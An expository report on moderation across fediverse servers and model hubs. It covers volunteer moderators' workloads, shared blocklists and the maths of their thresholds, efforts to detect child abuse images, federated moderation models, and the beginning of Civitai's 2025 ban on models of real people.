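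Most of those people are volunteers. Spencer-Smith and Tomaz studied what happened to them after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, when Mastodon grew from 300,000 monthly users to 2.5 million in two months. Mastodon.uno, the largest Italian server, gained 10,000 users in two days. At the peak, its new users published ten posts a second, and the team stopped removing posts for two to three months. The team grew easily from five moderators to ten because people considered the job prestigious. A year later, the server had almost 70,000 registered users, or about 7,000 per moderator.

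The strain lasted longest on big general servers. At Mastodon.world, some of the new moderators gradually left while the workload stayed high. Reports also became harder to judge. Moderators can deal with spam in two clicks, but they have to read the whole exchange to judge a complaint about a post on the war in Gaza. Small servers built around a shared interest had an easier time. Sanctions did not rise at Openbiblio.social, a server for German-speaking library workers. Its administrator thought this was partly because many members know one another offline.

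None of the seven servers reported defederating more often. Instead, they closed registrations for a while, approved new members by hand or found more moderators. Beehaw could do little of this because its newcomers were arriving through other servers. It could vet everyone who applied to join Beehaw, but it had no say over who joined lemmy.world. When open registration on one server creates work on another, the second server's only real defence is to cut the connection.

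A sample of seven servers cannot show how common any of this is. These seven were chosen because they had grown suddenly, and all of them had survived. Kissane and Kazemi note that fediverse servers have a history of collapsing, often from overwork and lack of money. Attacks add to the work, as when people posted child abuse images on Lemmy in 2023.

### Refusing a hub or a family of models

A company or site that handles open-weight models would be in much the same position as the 700-person server that wants to block mastodon.social if it refused a large source outright. For example, an inference provider that stopped taking models from Hugging Face because the hub carries refusal-stripped ones would lose access to a vast number of ordinary models. Hugging Face, as the dominant hub, would barely be affected by the loss of one customer.

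Refusing a popular family of base models would cause problems for a slightly different reason. Most of the files Wang and colleagues collected were adapters for general image models. A hub that refused everything built on a given family would keep out every abusive adapter for it, but it would also turn away the artists and hobbyists who use the same base for harmless things. Those users could take their work to another hub, as Beehaw's members could move to a server that was still connected.

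A hub has one advantage over Beehaw in that it can remove one file and keep the rest. To do this, it needs enough people, or good enough software, to identify which files to remove.

A model hub also has less to gain from refusing a model family than an administrator has from blocking a server. An administrator who blocks a badly moderated server can reconnect once moderation improves, which gives the blocked server's operators a reason to improve it. A developer cannot repair a base model that people have already downloaded. The hub's refusal could at most influence the developer's next release, and only if the hub were large enough for the developer to care.

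## Shared blocklists on Mastodon and Lemmy

Most of the servers that administrators block are small and obscure, unlike Threads, which they had months to argue about. Gehl's *Fediverse Blocklists* (2025) draws on interviews with people who run servers and people who compile lists of servers to block. One of them told Gehl that a troll can buy a cheap domain name, install Pleroma on a cheap machine, and be calling strangers racial slurs 20 minutes later. If an administrator blocks that server, its owner can start another. The fediverse had more than 24,000 servers, according to *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* (2023), a guide from the privacy newsletter The Nexus. No volunteer can monitor that many, so administrators began to share what they found.

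### From a hashtag to a file

The sharing began with #FediBlock, a hashtag that two users, the artist Marcia X and Ginger, created so that people could publicly warn one another about harassing accounts, including trolls who had moved from one server to another. Anyone who follows the hashtag sees the warnings and decides what to do about them. Some moderators still rely on it, including four of the twelve people Zhang and colleagues interviewed. But warnings soon scroll out of sight, so an administrator who opens a server a year later will have missed them. By 2023 there were also hundreds of servers that most administrators would want to block, and entering them by hand was tedious and error-prone.

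Two changes to Mastodon made it practical to share whole lists. Version 3.0 let each server publish the list of domains it blocks (Eleanor, 2019, *Mastodon 3.0*). In early 2023, Mastodon began letting administrators upload a list to suspend or limit hundreds of servers at once. Three shared lists came into wide use that year, and two more followed in 2024. One administrator, who posts as "the people's eva", wrote that the server "wouldn't have lasted a month" without the shared lists.

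### How a server gets onto a list

Maintainers start most shared lists by collecting the blocklists of several servers, counting how many of them block each domain, and keeping the domains that reach some threshold.

Rohan Kumar, who publishes as Seirdy, compiles Tier-0. A domain normally has to appear on at least 15 of 27 source lists to be included, and Seirdy then makes some exceptions by hand. Zhang and colleagues note that he keeps the identities of the sources private. The list had about 380 servers when The Nexus described it. In *Fediverse blocklists*, Seirdy offers it as a starting point for servers that want to meet the Mastodon Server Covenant's moderation standard, and encourages administrators to add and remove entries.

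From Tier-0 he uses his judgment to pick a shorter list, FediNuke, with a little over 140 servers. *Fediverse blocklists* explains that he considers how severe a server's behaviour is, how notorious the server has become, and how likely it is to reach people elsewhere. A vile server that has little contact with other servers may be left off FediNuke because it is unlikely to trouble a new administrator. The servers on the list tend to have staff who urge people to kill themselves, publish private information about other users or do no moderation at all.

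Garden Fence uses fewer sources and a stricter threshold. It lists a domain only if at least six of its seven source servers block it, which produced 136 entries. Its documentation warns administrators that they will want to block other servers too.

CARIAD, a blocklist from the nonprofit IFTAS, included any domain that at least 51% of the most-used Mastodon servers blocked, after a manual review. IFTAS also publishes Do Not Interact, a shorter list of domains it recommends that everyone defederate from. The web app FediCheck could apply both lists to a Mastodon server automatically, with a label from a standard glossary giving the reason for each block.

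The Bad Space, created by a developer called Ro, has a much lower threshold. It lists a server once two independent moderation communities have acted against it, and sorts the reasons into categories such as racism, transphobia and ableism. In 2023 it had over 3,300 entries, more than one in eight servers on the network by The Nexus's figures. Ro intends it as a searchable catalogue. Each entry has a "heat rating" that rises with the share of sources blocking the server, and there were ten sources when Gehl wrote. An administrator who wants a blocklist picks a heat level and downloads the servers above it.

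Fediseer, which began as a tool for Lemmy, lets administrators make public statements about other servers instead of producing a single list. In a guarantee, one administrator vouches that another server is not a source of spam, and these guarantees link together into a chain of trust. An endorsement expresses general approval and a censure expresses disapproval, with tags for the reasons. Fediseer blocks nothing by itself, but a Lemmy administrator can choose a few others whose judgment seems sound and block the servers they have censured. This makes it clear whose judgment the administrator is relying on, which is hard to tell from a list with private sources.

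### When sources copy one another

The strength of 15 out of 27 as evidence depends on whether the 27 administrators made their decisions separately.

Suppose that each of them wrongly blocks any given harmless server 10% of the time. That is a high error rate, chosen to keep the sums simple. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least 15 of them make the same mistake about the same server is

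P(15 or more errors) = Σ C(27, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(27−k), summed from k = 15 to 27 ≈ 0.000000005

or about 1 in 190 million. A list built this way would practically never include a harmless server.

Now suppose that 15 of the 27 administrators copy one popular list. If that list wrongly includes a harmless server, all 15 block it and the server reaches the threshold. The other 12 administrators are too few to reach 15 on their own, so the chance of a wrongful listing is the chance that the copied list is wrong, which is 10%. Anyone looking at the final tally would see 15 separate blocks whether the administrators had copied a list or decided independently.

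Even limited copying can make a wrongful listing much more likely. If seven administrators copy one list and the other 20 decide independently, the chance is about 1 in 24,000, which is still small but nearly 8,000 times higher than with no copying.

In practice, administrators influence one another. The Nexus points out that some servers share moderators, and others have moderators who are friends or who decide jointly. When someone announces a block on #FediBlock, or a widely used list adds a server, other administrators often follow, some without checking the evidence first. Nobody has measured how much this affects Tier-0, and outsiders can't while its sources are private. One suggestion is to count connected servers as a single source.

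Seirdy writes in *Fediverse blocklists* that blocks lead to further blocks, which leaves little room for mistakes or retractions. His remedy is to include only servers that one particular server, pleroma.envs.net, also blocks. A wrongly listed server then has to convince only the administrator of pleroma.envs.net, however many others have copied the block. This makes errors easier to undo, but not rarer. A list of dangerous models that counted removals by different hubs would have the same problem, since removals would lead to further removals.

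Even without copying, choosing a threshold involves a trade-off. A server that mainly harasses Black or transgender people may be known only to the few administrators whose members it targets. The table compares three thresholds for a harmless server and for a harmful one that each source has a 30% chance of having blocked. The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that sources decide independently.

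| Threshold | Chance of listing the harmless server (each source wrong 10% of the time) | Chance of listing the harmful server (each source blocks it 30% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 27, as for Tier-0 | 1 in 190 million | 0.5% |
| 6 of 7, as for Garden Fence | 1 in 160,000 | 0.4% |
| 2 of 10, as for The Bad Space | 26% | 85% |

The 26% is not alarming by itself. It would fall to 0.4% if each source were wrong only 1% of the time, and an administrator can always require a higher heat rating. But the right-hand column shows why somebody worried about targeted harassment might accept a low threshold, since a high one would almost never catch the server in question.

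IFTAS warns that CARIAD "does not protect LGBTQ, BIPOC, BAME or other marginalised communities". One person told Zhang and colleagues that this was because CARIAD draws on the biggest servers, which are mostly run by white men who are not transgender. If so, sampling more servers like these would not have helped.

Administrators agree more easily on blocking a server when its material is plainly unacceptable. In November 2026 the FBI seized the domain of Baraag.net, a large Mastodon server that hosted what IFTAS's *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026) calls explicit and potentially illegal content. The Swedish blogger Anders_S writes in *FBI stängde stor Mastodonsajt* (2026) that most of the fediverse had blocked Baraag for years, so the seizure made no difference to anyone else on the network. Like Gab, Baraag had stayed online despite the blocks.

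### Wrongful listings

Oliphant, another pseudonymous administrator, published some of the first widely used lists, which merged the blocklists of servers that Oliphant trusted. When those servers disagreed about how severely to treat a domain, the merged list used the most lenient treatment, according to the project's own description, *blocklists*. The lists came in several tiers, so administrators could choose between a short list with broad support and a longer one.

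One of the trusted sources was a single-user server whose user was uncomfortable with discussions of sex and romance and had blocked accordingly. Seirdy, whose account The Nexus quotes, saw nothing wrong with doing that on a personal server, but the blocks became a problem when they ended up on a list for strangers to import. Tyr, from the server pettingzoo.co, found it on an Oliphant list called unified-max. He argued that offering a list with such blocks was a form of homophobia, because it could cut off queer communities that talk openly about sex.

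Oliphant generally holds that administrators must answer for every block on their servers, including those they import. This is fair as a statement of who has the final say but less convincing as a safeguard, since people import lists because they have no time to examine hundreds of servers. Oliphant also told Gehl that the lists were "extremely threatening" to "bigots", which may well be true of many complaints but doesn't answer Tyr's. By January 2025, Oliphant's main list combined Tier-0, Garden Fence and Do Not Interact, so it no longer drew directly on one person's private blocks.

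The dispute over The Bad Space was much angrier. In 2023 a software bug briefly put a prominent LGBT-focused server in its catalogue. Some critics called the project "pure concentrated transphobia" and alleged a plot to build it into every new copy of Mastodon. The Nexus regards much of that campaign as racialized disinformation, but found other people's criticism useful. The Nexus' *It's possible to talk about The Bad Space without being racist* discusses their questions about how appeals should work and how to limit the damage from a mistake.

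In the interview with Gehl, Ro replied that people kept making the project about one person's preferences when its entries came from "an amalgamation of sources" with long experience. This answers the accusation of a personal grudge. It doesn't address bugs, because a software fault can put a server on the blocklist regardless of what the sources decided.

Shared blocklists can do more harm than hiding a few posts. The Nexus describes a popular Twitter blocklist that included many transgender people who had done nothing wrong. According to a thread from 2018, independent artists on that list lost their income because customers could no longer see them. Small communities on the fediverse also depend on being visible to everyone else.

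Auditing the lists for this kind of bias would be useful, but nobody knows how many servers are run by or for any particular group, so there is no baseline for judging whether a list includes too many of them. Counting the servers is also difficult, and Seirdy raises the case of a single server for a marginalized group that splits into several. If a list blocked all of them, the group would look more heavily represented even though the same people were affected.

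### Getting off a list

With Oliphant's lists, a blocked server's administrator had to make amends with the servers that had blocked it. Oliphant gave Gehl the example of a server that eight out of ten sources block. If one of them relents, the server falls from Tier 0 to Tier 1, a list that fewer people will import. Oliphant said this rarely happened because most people repeat whatever got them blocked.

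The Bad Space has a form for appeals. Its members interview the administrator who is appealing and then vote. IFTAS also has a written appeals procedure. Its director, Jaz-Michael King, told Gehl that advising people to sever human connections creates a duty to advise them when to restore those connections.

The quality of an appeal depends on how well the original block was documented. Seirdy publishes what moderators call receipts, links or screenshots that document particular incidents, which let another administrator check an entry without repeating the whole investigation. But receipts can't document every reason for a block. Administrators sometimes defederate because the other side refuses to discuss a problem, and no single screenshot will show that. Publishing evidence can also expose the person who collected it, or the person who reported the abuse, to legal trouble.

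Winning an appeal may change little if the blocklist is a file that people download, because removing a server from the file doesn't unblock it on servers that imported an earlier copy. Seirdy warns that repeatedly importing Tier-0 won't undo withdrawn blocks, and publishes a separate list of retractions for people who use FediBlockHole, a program that updates blocks automatically. Anyone who imported the list by hand and forgot about it will keep blocking servers that have since been removed from it.

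Mastodon gives some protection when administrators import a blocklist. When Gehl uploaded lists to servers he runs, the software displayed a warning showing which connections he was about to cut, with a prompt to confirm.

### What moderators do with the lists

Compiling a shared blocklist requires administrators to publish their blocks or pass them on privately. Only about a fifth of the Mastodon servers that Zhang and colleagues examined published their blocklists.

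The share of servers publishing a blocklist rose steadily with size, from 13.9% of those with 10 to 24 active users to 45.3% of those with 1,000 or more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger servers have more people to do the work, or users who expect more from them. Small servers still matter to anyone compiling a shared list because there are so many of them. Those with fewer than 50 active users published 151 of the 348 lists in the breakdown by size, which covers 1,711 of the servers.

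Among the 169 servers that gave reasons for blocking, 70% mentioned spam, 50% harassment or trolling, and 47% bots. Hate speech came next at 38%, followed by child abuse material at 34% and misinformation at 30%. Transphobia and adult content were at 22% each, and racism at 18%. These are percentages of servers, so they don't show how many blocked domains each reason accounts for.

A simple count of blocks is also less informative when administrators block for different reasons. A server could appear on 15 source lists because eight administrators objected to spam and seven to pornography. The total would not help an administrator who welcomes adult content, because it doesn't separate the two reasons.

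The twelve interviewees, from seven countries, differed over how much to trust other people's lists. Those who put safety first were the most willing to use them. One moderator of a server with over 700 active users expected that leaving a known bad server unblocked would only lead to harassment, reports and the same block a few months later. Another interviewee thought a mistaken block was easy to fix, because someone would write in to complain about losing touch with friends. That is probably true on an attentive server, but it depends on people noticing the block.

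Others valued openness more and waited for their own users to report a problem. One feared that queer users, who have been targets of mass-reporting on big platforms, would face campaigns on the fediverse to get their servers blocked.

A few insisted on reviewing each block themselves. A New Zealander who runs three small servers did not want to apply "someone else's moral judgment" to an entire community. Some of the sceptics still used shared lists occasionally, and one said they would consider importing a list if neo-Nazi servers appeared too quickly to deal with by hand.

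Time seems to matter about as much as principle. Four of the twelve interviewees mentioned using FediCheck, and one, on a server with over 300 active users, said their small team had no time to do the job manually. When Zhang and colleagues showed a trial interface, seven liked being able to filter blocks by category. Interviewees also asked to see the date and source of each block, and whether a moderator had chosen it or inherited it from a list.

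Twelve people can't represent thousands of moderators, and moderators who agree to an hour-long interview about blocklists are probably more thoughtful about them than most. So the interviews are better evidence of moderators' reasons than of how common each practice is.

### From downloads to subscriptions

In 2026 IFTAS announced that it was shutting down CARIAD's web service, probably by the end of September, and told administrators to stop using it immediately because it was already broken. IFTAS is replacing the service with files that people can download or subscribe to, at agreement levels of 51%, 66% and 80%. It still publishes Do Not Interact and a list of spam services and abandoned servers. A new "omnibus" file combines both of these with the 51% list, so an administrator who wants a single file gets the loosest of the three thresholds.

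Subscriptions solve the main problem with downloads if the software removes withdrawn entries as well as adding new ones. GoToSocial, a smaller fediverse program, already imports lists automatically, and IFTAS praises its design. Mastodon users have depended on separate tools such as FediBlockHole.

In April 2026 Mastodon won a €614,000 agreement with the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source software. In *Sovereign Tech Agency funding*, Mastodon promised that administrators would be able to subscribe to shared blocklists by the end of the year, and either apply them automatically or review each suggestion first. It also promised to support FIRES, a protocol by the developer Emelia Smith that treats the entries on a list as advice for each server to consider, which suits administrators who want help without giving up the final decision.

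Mastodon delivered part of this on 2 December, when it released version 5.0 with what it calls the first step of block and allow list synchronisation (Mastodon, 2026). The feature is experimental, and administrators have to switch it on. Mastodon plans to make it available to everyone in the next release. FIRES does not appear in the developer notes Mastodon published a week earlier, so support for the protocol is probably still to come.

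Easier subscriptions will revive an old objection to blocklists. ActivityPub co-author Christine Lemmer-Webber argued in 2022 that moderation by blocklist "always converges on centralization", because everyone ends up relying on the same few lists. Email has partly centralized, and a handful of providers now handle most of it. King answers that people who dislike IFTAS's lists needn't use them. That holds as long as there are several good lists and a server can manage without any particular one. The Nexus adds that lists can work against centralization. Mastodon's app began steering newcomers to mastodon.social partly because they might otherwise land on a server that hadn't blocked the worst offenders, and a shared list gives a small server the same protection.

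Subscriptions could also make the copying problem worse. A server that automatically applies CARIAD's 51% file blocks every domain on it. Unless IFTAS excludes such servers from its count, their copied blocks will raise the agreement on those domains. A domain could climb from 51% to 80% without anyone reviewing it again. Marking inherited blocks, as one moderator suggested to Zhang and colleagues, would let list compilers count only the blocks that someone had decided on.

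## Detecting child abuse images across independent servers

Administrators disagree about Threads, adult content and much else, and those disagreements carry over into shared blocklists. Photographs and videos of real children being abused are a simpler case because they are illegal almost everywhere and very few administrators want them. But they are difficult to find and to handle lawfully.

### Two days on 25 servers

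For *Child Safety on Federated Social Media*, Thiel and DiResta (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for child abuse images on the 25 largest Mastodon servers they could access. They collected public posts for two days and ran the attached media through two automated services. Microsoft's PhotoDNA compares pictures with known abuse images, and Google's SafeSearch estimates how sexually explicit a picture is. They stored none of the media and reported the matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States.

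Roughly 325,000 posts produced 112 matches with known abuse images, or about 34 per 100,000 posts, and the first match came after about five minutes. *Digesting the “Child Safety on Federated Social Media” Report*, from the fediverse news site We Distribute, adds that SafeSearch identified 554 explicit items with hashtags or keywords common in exploitation communities. The 20 most common of these hashtags appeared 1,930 times, mostly on posts with no media. The text in the posts was mainly about trading material elsewhere or grooming children.

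Chadwick (2023), in *Mastodon has child sexual abuse content problem, researchers say*, described Mastodon as "teeming" with such content. We Distribute objected to headlines like this because most of the matches came from one part of the network. Thiel, who posts on Mastodon as det, confirmed that they were mainly on a single Japanese server. When another user asked how many of the matches Oliphant's shortest blocklist would have stopped, Thiel checked and found 87%. That is a good result for a list not designed for this purpose, but it leaves about 15 matches in two days. The largest source after the Japanese server was Mastodon's flagship server, which few administrators can realistically block.

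The true number of abuse images was probably higher, because PhotoDNA recognises only images that somebody has already catalogued, and the researchers looked only at public posts.

Japanese servers feature so heavily partly because laws differ. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Common Abuses on Mastodon* explains that Japan bans possession of real abuse images but permits drawn or computer-generated ones. US law often protects such drawings unless they are obscene, and EU countries differ. Japanese users moved to Mastodon because they could run servers that welcomed such drawings. Thiel and DiResta, quoted by Hypertext, report that most of the real abuse images they detected came from the same servers. On one of the largest, 11 of the 20 most common hashtags related to paedophilia.

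A disagreement about values is part of the problem, because tolerance of drawings attracted people who traded photographs. Many Western servers have responded by blocking Japanese servers wholesale. Thiel called this "a blunt instrument" that lets the damage continue out of sight. He hoped that, with easier tools, the Japanese administrators would remove what is already illegal in Japan, as long as the lists of known images kept drawings separate.

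### How an image match works

An ordinary file hash identifies exact copies of a picture or a model file, but resizing a photograph changes its hash. PhotoDNA instead uses a perceptual hash, a code computed from the picture's visual pattern, so two versions of one photograph get similar codes.

A child-protection organisation first confirms that an image shows abuse and adds its hash to a list. When somebody uploads a picture to a site that uses the list, software computes the new picture's hash and measures how far it is from each listed one. It reports a match if

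distance(new hash, listed hash) ≤ threshold

for any hash on the list. A higher threshold catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that happen to look similar to the software. A person therefore usually needs to check a match before anybody acts on it. The site never needs a copy of the original abuse image, only its hash.

Hash matching cannot recognise a new image, and it misses some edited copies of listed ones. We Distribute also points out that people can make an innocent picture whose hash matches a listed one. These weaknesses give the organisations that keep the lists a reason not to publish them, since anyone trading abuse images could use a public list to check which ones were on it.

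### Access and legal duties

That secrecy is hard to maintain on a network where a troll can set up a server in 20 minutes. PhotoDNA and similar services vet applicants and reject some of them, and an administrator with 50 users and no legal department is unlikely to be accepted. IFTAS (2023) wrote that child-safety bodies "are not open to working with thousands of ActivityPub service providers". Caution is one reason, and duplicate reports are another. If a picture spreads to 500 servers and every administrator reports it, NCMEC receives 500 reports about it.

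Thiel and DiResta concluded that the fediverse would need some central components, such as one or more clearing houses to scan content for many servers. They also suggested extending ActivityPub so that a server could attach its scan result to a post and other servers would not have to repeat the scan. A server that tolerated abuse could presumably attach a false result, so recipients would still have to decide which servers to trust.

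In the United States, an administrator who learns of an abuse image must report it to NCMEC. According to Fediverse Report, they must also preserve the image for the authorities while hiding it from users and restricting access to it. Deleting it, which is most people's instinct, could therefore break the law. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, though IFTAS interprets it as not requiring small services to scan for such content. In the EU, the legal basis for voluntary scanning is insecure. The *Joint statement calling for a durable legal framework to protect children* (2026) from the IWF, a British charity that compiles a list of known abuse images, calls for a lasting law to support such scanning.

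Some people exploit these duties. IFTAS knows of several cases in which someone uploaded abuse images to a server to traumatise its moderators or to report the server to the police.

### The attack on Lemmy

In late August 2023, new accounts on lemmy.world began posting child abuse images in several of its communities. On Mastodon, such material had mostly stayed out of ordinary users' sight, but these posters seem to have wanted people to see it. On 28 August, Lemmy.world (2023) began requiring applications to sign up, blaming "malicious bot accounts". The next day, the images kept coming from accounts on other servers, which lemmy.world could not vet. Its administrators then closed the community receiving most of them, a forum for joke posts.

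The images had already spread to other servers. Fediverse Report's *Last Week in Fediverse* explains that when anyone on a Lemmy server follows a community on another server, their own server stores copies of that community's images. Lemmy.world was the biggest server, so most others held copies of its images, and many administrators now had abuse images on their machines that none of their own users had posted.

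Lemmy gave administrators few ways to respond. Unlike Mastodon, it had no setting for accepting another server's text while rejecting its images, and picking out individual images for deletion was difficult. Some administrators deleted every image from other servers. Several gave up running a server because they decided it was no longer worth the risk. The team at lemm.ee planned to turn off image uploads and modify the software to stop it saving other servers' images.

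The administrator of another server, dbzer0, wrote a program called Lemmy Safety. It uses an AI model to judge what a picture shows, so it doesn't need access to a secret list and can catch images that nobody has catalogued. The first version searched a server's stored images and deleted anything suspicious. A later version also checked new images before the server saved them, including those arriving from elsewhere. This check needed a graphics processor to finish within the ten seconds Lemmy allowed for each upload.

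Automatic deletion could conflict with the US duty to preserve evidence. The dbzer0 administrator proposed saving suspected images for review, but one of Lemmy's two main developers replied that this was "not something we have time for rn". At the time, there were also reports of videos that opened with a few seconds of an ordinary TikTok clip before switching to abuse, so a moderator had to watch a video to the end to be sure it contained none.

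### IFTAS's shared scanner

IFTAS tried to build something close to the clearing house that Thiel and DiResta had recommended. Servers that opted in to its Content Classification Service automatically sent IFTAS each post that their users wrote or interacted with. IFTAS discarded posts without media, hashed the remaining files and compared the hashes with several databases. Staff reviewed the matches, reported abuse to NCMEC, told the server concerned and kept whatever the law required.

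The pilot ran for 26 weeks with eight servers, while other administrators waited to join. IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025) gives the results:

| | Pilot total |
|---|---|
| Accounts on the eight servers | about 450,000 (30,000 active each month) |
| Posts received | 3.9 million |
| Media files checked | 1.86 million |
| Files reported to NCMEC | 80, in 53 reports |
| Rate | 4.29 per 100,000 files |

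All the matched files showed real victims, and none was drawn or AI-generated. IFTAS did not report some other matches because its reviewers lacked the expertise to classify them. The databases kept by child-protection hotlines worked far better than the commercial ones, which produced most of the few false matches.

Eighty files in 3.9 million posts is about 2 per 100,000, far below the 34 per 100,000 that Thiel and DiResta found. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of servers. Without the matches that Oliphant's blocklist would have stopped, their rate falls to roughly 5 per 100,000. The remaining difference could come from the databases used or from chance, since only about 15 matches remain.

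IFTAS estimated that the whole network, with 1.6 billion posts, holds "many tens of thousands" of copies of known abuse images. The pilot's ratios give about 33,000. The pilot's eight volunteers are not a random sample, and IFTAS expects the real number to be higher because criminals prefer servers where no one looks for them. Even on the pilot's servers, some users openly advertised material for sale before moving to an encrypted service, apparently believing that Mastodon could not detect them.

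The low rate also makes it hard to rely on an AI classifier alone. The dbzer0 administrator guessed that Lemmy Safety wrongly flags just under 1% of images. Out of 100,000 ordinary uploads, it could therefore delete close to 1,000 innocent pictures, compared with about four known abuse images at the pilot's rate. The classifier would also catch some new abuse images, and a much larger share of its deletions would be correct during an attack, but at quiet times nearly everything it deletes is likely to be innocent.

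### Why the service closed

Running the scanning technology alone cost more than $60,000 a year. Legal work and human review cost far more, and IFTAS's *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work* (2025) puts the planned budget for the whole organisation, including the scanner, at $1.2 million. IFTAS had applied for two grants totalling $300,000, but both required matching funds, and no one had committed any money.

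IFTAS had raised over $400,000 in the previous 18 months, but its appeals to companies, charities and users during 2024 brought in just under $10,000, including about $400 a month in regular donations. That would have covered less than a sixth of the scanner's annual technology costs. King, IFTAS's director, had never drawn a salary. He wrote that everyone he approached thought the work was vital but "not aligned with our current funding goals".

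IFTAS's *January 2025 Update* (2025) reported enough money to last until the end of April. In February IFTAS gave itself until the end of the month to find more, and in March IFTAS (2025) announced that it was closing the scanner. IFTAS deleted the scanner's data, except for evidence it had to keep for a year, and kept the code in case someone could fund the scanner again.

No service seems to have taken over the whole job. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, scans for known abuse images for free, but only for its customers. In July 2025 the IWF announced Image Intercept, which checks uploads against its list and blocks matches before a server stores them. It is meant for small services, so it could fill much of the gap. But when IFTAS published *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025), it was still working out whether Image Intercept was compatible with Mastodon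 and similar software, what it would cost and which servers would qualify. Developers were also working on open-source matching tools. These would spare servers from writing their own software, but somebody would still have to provide a list and review the matches.

Volunteers are still overworked. IFTAS's *The 2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Report Is Here* announced a survey that found one moderator for every 3,500 users, with a fifth of administrators and moderators reporting trauma or exhaustion. Spam had overtaken child abuse material as the top concern for most teams. Teams that cannot scan for abuse images will seldom see them, while spam is obvious, so this change does not show progress against abuse material.

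### Sharing a model instead of a list

Servers could also train a detection model together without handing their data to a central organisation. Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, built and tested such a system, FedMod, for written posts.

Each administrator labels a small number of posts, 128 in the main test, and uses them to train a language model on their own server. The server then looks for others with similar interests by comparing lists of trending hashtags. It scores each pair of servers by dividing the number of hashtags they share by the number of different hashtags across both lists. Having picked the two closest, it requests their models' weights and averages them with its own:

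new weights = (own weights + first partner's weights + second partner's weights) ÷ 3

By default, the cycle repeats every 24 hours. The labelled posts never leave their server, but each model learns something from the other servers' labels.

The researchers tested this with 219,577 posts from 50 Mastodon servers, on three tasks: spotting harmful posts, spotting posts by bots, and deciding which posts need a content warning. They scored the models by macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision (P), the share of flagged posts that deserved it, with recall (R), the share of deserving posts that the model flagged:

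F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the posts a model should flag and one for the posts it shouldn't. A model that flags nothing still scores nearly 0.5, because it gets 0 on the first group and close to 1 on the second. The table includes that baseline, calculated from each category's share of all posts.

| Task | Share of posts | Flagging nothing | Model trained on one server | FedMod |
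|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 7.5% | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Posts by bots | 19.4% | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Content warnings | 5.0% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Cooperation helped on every task, but 0.71 is a weaker result than it appears. If FedMod scores about 0.96 on ordinary posts, as a model that flags nothing would, then it scores only about 0.46 on harmful ones. If its precision and recall are equal, it would miss more than half of the harmful posts, and more than half of the posts it flagged would be harmless. That might be accurate enough for deciding what a moderator reads first, but it is far too inaccurate for automatic removal.

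FedMod coped well with careless labelling. When Bin Zia and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels at random, its advantage over models trained on one server grew slightly. It also coped when half of the servers were more tolerant of harmful posts than the rest. Directly opposed policies were a bigger problem. When a quarter of servers labelled harmful posts as fine and fine posts as harmful, the other servers still did slightly better than they would have alone, but when half did so, cooperation made the results worse. The test only approximates real disagreement, because real servers rarely disagree that completely and the "harmful" labels came from Google's Perspective classifier, not from administrators.

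None of this is easily applied to abuse images, because each server would need its own labelled collection to train a model, and volunteers cannot lawfully build one. FedMod could handle some of the spam and harassment for moderators, but servers would still need a list of known abuse images from an organisation permitted to keep one.

### What moderators would accept

A technically sound tool is of little use if administrators refuse to install it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who run or moderate servers in six countries for the Oxford-led study *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media*. Each session lasted about two hours and used mock-ups of possible tools and invented scenarios, such as an AI deleting a long-standing member's post. Nine of the 20 worked on servers for LGBTQ+ communities, where people have particular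 reason to distrust automated moderation, so the group may be warier of it than administrators in general.

Most wanted an assistant that gathers context and flags problems but leaves the decisions to people. It might show the conversation around a reported post, or explain to a European administrator why a post about American politics was offensive. They wanted to be able to undo anything it did, and thought the administrator must be accountable for the assistant's mistakes.

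Several administrators made an exception for child abuse images and accepted automatic action against them. One, who ran a Mastodon server and a Lemmy server and already used an automatic scanner, wanted suspected images deleted at once "whether it's false or not", because a report might otherwise wait ten hours for someone to come online. Another was glad not to have to look at such images but insisted that any automatic action be reversible. A third thought a human should review everything, "even the most obvious things".

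Hiding a suspected image and keeping it in restricted storage would meet most of these demands. Users would stop seeing it immediately, mistakes could be reversed, and an American administrator would still have the evidence. IFTAS has asked developers for a similar feature for moderators, which would show reported media blurred and in greyscale until the moderator chooses to see more.

The use of data is harder to agree on. Many interviewees wanted any AI to run on their own server, with no posts leaving it, which would rule out a service like IFTAS's scanner. Some were willing to exchange limited signals such as hashes of spam, and some thought servers needed to cooperate against child abuse in particular. FedMod keeps posts on their original server, but it learns from moderators' labels, and a few interviewees objected to that too. One said an AI "should not snoop and check past moderations".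 Another, who runs three small services, doubted that volunteers' decisions were good enough to learn from.

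## Civitai's 2025 bans and the copies that survived them

In May 2025, Civitai, the main hub for adapters that work with image models, decided to remove every model of a real person. Tens of thousands of them were already flagged in its own records, so its search was easier than that of fediverse volunteers, who had to search millions of posts to find a few dozen illegal images. Civitai planned to finish within the week. By July, users had put thousands of copies of the models on Hugging Face.

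### Models of real people before the bans

Civitai opened in November 2022. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 231,252 models on the site in January 2025. Nearly all were adapters, and 33,804 of those carried the site's flag for an identifiable person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched for the tag "Celebrity" and found 34,439 models with a total of 14.9 million downloads. Some of the people imitated were not widely known. Over 1,000 of the models had an Instagram tag, and one of their subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of about 2,000 models of real people that the researchers examined more closely, 96% were of women.

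Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its site, but it allowed models that could produce such images elsewhere. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes online groups whose members downloaded these models, made pornography with them at home and posted it on other sites. People who wanted deepfakes mostly asked for a tool to make them rather than a single picture. Biometric Update reports a study of requests that users posted on Civitai before its 2025 ban on content depicting real people, in which 86% of the requests for deepfakes involved these tools, called adapters.

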